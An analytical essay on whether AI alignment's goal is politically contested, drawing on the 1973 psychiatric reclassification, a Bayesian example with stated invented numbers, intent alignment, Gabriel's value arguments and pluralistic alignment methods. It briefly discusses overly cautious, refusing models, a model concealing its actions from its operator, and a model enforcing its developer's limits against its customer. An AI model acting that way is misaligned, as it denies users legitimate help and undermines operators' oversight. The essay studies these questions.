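In December 1973 the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from the association's list of mental disorders. Until then, a psychiatrist who claimed to have made a gay patient heterosexual was claiming a cure. The vote did not change any patient's condition, but the same result could no longer be a cure because the profession no longer considered homosexuality an illness.

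Evidence contributed to the decision. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had shown that experts could not tell gay men from straight men by their personality test results. Her finding undermined the belief that gay men were generally disturbed, but it could not refute someone who considered homosexuality a disorder in itself. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the change, argued that a disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability to function socially, which was a proposal about what the word should mean. Gay activists had been disrupting the association's meetings since 1970. Opponents of the change forced a referendum in 1974, and about 58 percent of voters supported the trustees.

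In this case, a dispute changed the meaning of success, which supports the argument about alignment. But the case also weakens that argument in two ways. Psychiatry is a branch of medicine, so contested targets are not unique to alignment. The new definition has also lasted for more than 50 years, which shows that a contested target can become settled.

Most of what happened to AI safety programs resembles the gun case more than the psychiatric one. Officials withheld money, removed a director and restricted publication, as they could have done to a laboratory that studies proteins. The reversal in NIST's instructions is closer to the psychiatric case, although the White House ordered the agency to delete topics without declaring bias harmless.

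OpenAI reversed itself more clearly when it stopped marking models down for calling the flat Earth a misconception and told them to emphasise the best-supported position. A model trained to follow the old rule could fail the new one without any change in its abilities. But no official is known to have demanded the reversal.

### A Bayesian example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much such evidence should change someone's mind. The numbers in this example are invented. The hypothesis is that disputed targets affect programs in ways that ordinary politics does not. Someone who starts with even odds can picture 200 possible histories, with the hypothesis true in 100 and false in 100.

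Suppose governments rename their safety institutes in 90 of the first 100 histories and 60 of the second 100. Renaming is common in both because governments have many reasons to do it, such as a new emphasis on security. The hypothesis is true in 90 of the 150 histories with a renaming, so seeing one raises the observer's confidence in the hypothesis only from 50 to 60 percent.

Suppose that someone in power reverses the definition of success in 70 of the first 100 histories and 20 of the second 100. The lower figure is a guess, but the gun and stem cell cases are some reason to keep it low, because politicians fought hard over both fields without reversing the scientific tests. The hypothesis is true in 70 of the 90 histories with a reversal, or about 78 percent.

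The general rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false).

The renaming multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, and the reversal multiplies them by 70 ÷ 20, or 3.5. Multiplying the two factors gives odds of 5.25 to 1, or 84 percent, but this is correct only if, within each group of 100 histories, a renaming makes a reversal neither more nor less likely. That condition may fail because the same officials may do both for the same reason. In the extreme case, where every government that reverses the definition also renames its institute, an observer who has seen the reversal learns nothing from the new name.

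| What the observer sees | Histories in which disputed targets matter specially | Histories in which they do not | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A renamed institute | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| A reversed definition of success | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Both, if they are unrelated within each group | 63 | 12 | 84% |
| Both, if every reversal comes with a renaming | 70 | 20 | 78% |

The American events of 2025 are much closer to the last row than to the one above it. Trump's appointees renamed the institute and ordered the deletions from NIST's guide within two months of each other, as parts of one program.

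The result also depends heavily on the guess of 20. That guess may be too low, because an administration that reverses most of its predecessor's policies might reverse a definition of success too, even if disputed targets are no different from others. Raising the guess to 50 lowers the result from 78 percent to 58. Someone who doubts that deleting topics from a guide counts as reversing a definition should also change their view less than the example suggests.

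### The objection from intent alignment

Many alignment researchers would reject the second step of the argument. They would say that making a model pursue whatever goal its operator chooses is a technical problem, which stays the same however often the goal changes.

Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, gave the best-known statement of this position. In 2018 he defined an AI system as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, which researchers often call intent alignment. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge, and deciding what anyone ought to want is a separate problem. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted.

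On this definition, the fights over model values are about how to use alignment. Two developers that could reliably control their models' motives might make different choices about whether a model should discuss current politics, but both would want a model that does not deceive them.

The misfired changes to Gemini and Grok support Christiano's view. Google did not want Gemini to depict a dark-skinned Nazi soldier, and xAI did not want Grok to praise Hitler, so each company failed by its own standard. A technique that prevented such failures would have helped both companies, even though they had opposing ideas of what was wrong with chatbots. Much alignment research also has a goal that barely changes with politics. For example, whether a model concealed what it was doing from its operator is mostly a question of fact, even if it is hard to investigate.

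Christiano also foresaw that politics could still harm alignment work. In a post quoted by Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, he worried that companies would use alignment to train extremely cautious models and that frustrated users would come to associate the whole problem with "making AI systems inoffensive". The GSA's March 2026 draft came close to this confusion, because its ban on refusals did not distinguish a lecture on diversity from a safeguard against weapons. Casper shared the worry but rejected the idea that work on existential risks is separate from work on present systems. The two share methods and staff, so a backlash against one can reach the other. Politics can therefore affect the funding and permission for intent alignment, as it did for gun research, even if the field's definition of success does not change.

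The word "operator" is a weak point in the definition. Anthropic wanted limits on Claude's use for surveillance, and the Pentagon did not. If a future model enforced those limits itself, it would be aligned with its developer and misaligned with its customer, and no measurement of its motives could show which of them it ought to obey. OpenAI settles that question for its own products by ranking instructions, but a government can demand a different ranking. Intent alignment separates the technical work from the question of which goal is right, but someone still has to decide whose goal the model should pursue.

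### Gabriel on methods and values

The objection also assumes that researchers can build the technique first and add the values later. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, calls this assumption the "simple thesis" and doubts it, arguing that the methods used to build AI may limit which values anyone can put into it.

Gabriel's main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. This closely resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. It is a poor match for theories of rights, which forbid some acts however much happiness they produce. Suppose reading one person's messages without permission takes 10 points from that person and gives 11 other people 1 point each. A system that maximises total points would read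 the messages. If the penalty were raised to 1,000 points, the system would still read them once 1,001 people benefited. A right is supposed to hold however many people would benefit from violating it, and he thought it might be difficult to guarantee that a system guided mainly by maximisation would respect rights in this way.

Gabriel argues that if a developer lets a system learn values from people instead of writing them down, the question of what to align AI with "simply returns in different guises". If a model imitates a moral expert, someone has to choose the expert. If it learns from the behaviour of millions, someone has to decide whether to include the cruel and the fanatical. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adds that data about some targets costs more and is less reliable than data about others. Records of what users click are cheap, while evidence of what is good for them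 is scarce, so a developer that changes its target may also have to change its method.

Gabriel wrote before companies trained chatbots on long written principles. His worry about rights is weaker now that a developer can state a prohibition in plain English, but it remains because training still turns those principles into rewards or examples. More recent experiments support his general point in a way he did not predict. When Graham and colleagues trained a model on right-leaning or left-leaning economics, its answers on crime and the environment shifted too. A developer that wants a model to combine free-market economics with progressive views on crime therefore cannot assume that training it on the first will leave the second unchanged. But Phan and colleagues trained a model towards a chosen standard of balance with about 1,000 prompts, so developers still have considerable, though not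 complete, freedom.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, says that separating technical from normative work is a convenient way to keep a paper's scope narrow but obscures how the two interact. The separation holds up best for work such as detecting deception, which nearly any operator would want. It is weakest where the training method depends on the values a developer wants the model to express. Success rates from natural science are therefore a better guide to the first kind of work than to the second.

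### Models for plural values

Some researchers accept that people will keep disagreeing and want models that can serve them anyway. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

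An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer: expand them, expand them with exemptions, or keep the present access for cars. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. A steerable model answers from a perspective that the user specifies, such as that of people who have difficulty walking. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population does. If half the residents want expansion, 30 percent want exemptions and 20 percent want no change, the model's answers should split the same way over many conversations. In symbols, the model should satisfy

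P_model(answer | question, group) ≈ P_people(answer | question, group).

Each kind requires someone to make a choice. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the first needs a way to decide which answers are reasonable, such as a minimum level of public support, and that a poorly chosen range of answers could create false balance. For the second, someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, since a developer may not want a model to speak for a hate group. For the third, someone has to choose a population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general product like ChatGPT should match.

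The choice of group can completely change the result. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80 percent prefer option A, and in the other 20 percent do, so the overall figure is 50 percent. A model that reverses the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure. If the groups were Democrats and Republicans, the model would have an ideal score for representing Americans while attributing each party's views to the other.

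Researchers often leave these choices unstated. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), which reviews the wider field, found that studies frequently do not define their target population and rarely use theory to justify their design. Of the 70 works on pluralism and related subjects that Wu and Bodhwani examined, only 29 specified both a pluralistic goal and an identifiable group of real people to test it against.

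There is a deeper objection to any method that combines values into one score. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin the idea that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there are no correct weights for a developer to discover. Letting people vote does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose three equal groups rank three defaults for a chatbot asked about abortion:

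| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present both sides | Take a position | Refuse |
| B | Take a position | Refuse | Present both sides |
| C | Refuse | Present both sides | Take a position |

Two of the three groups prefer presenting both sides to taking a position, two prefer taking a position to refusing, and two prefer refusing to presenting both sides. Whichever default is chosen, a majority would prefer one of the others. Gabriel cites this kind of result, which dates back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, as a limit on attempts to combine people's values.

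Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles, without waiting for agreement on the true morality. One possibility is to start from human rights, which people in many traditions support for different reasons. Another is to ask what rules people would choose if they did not know their beliefs or position in society. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might want opportunities for humans to control it. *Position* (2026) proposes a firmer minimum, a set of commitments that a model must meet whatever its users prefer. Some minimum of this kind already exists in practice, since governments as different as those of the United States and China want chatbots to refuse to help with nerve agents.

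People can agree on a principle and still dispute what it means. Trump and the legislators who wrote Colorado's first AI law, for example, could both have signed a statement in favour of fairness. Gabriel describes a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which converged on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but differed substantially over what those principles meant.

Pluralistic methods therefore change what the dispute is about without ending it, but that can still help. An argument over whether an opinion needs 5 or 15 percent support before a chatbot must mention it is narrower than an argument over which opinion is right, and both sides can inspect the number. Steerable models can also give opposing users what each of them wants, which makes the default behavior matter less. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns against measuring success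 only by the variety of answers, and argues that people need to be able to see where their values conflict. By that standard, a country where every citizen has a chatbot that agrees with them could be worse off than one with a single chatbot that explains what the other side thinks.

These methods work best for speech, because a system can give different users different answers. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the task as navigating among the conflicting values of the people and organisations that a system serves. Sometimes only one of those values can prevail. A chatbot can give the case for and against mass surveillance to anyone who asks, but if an agency tells it to work out which citizens attend which church, it must either comply or refuse.
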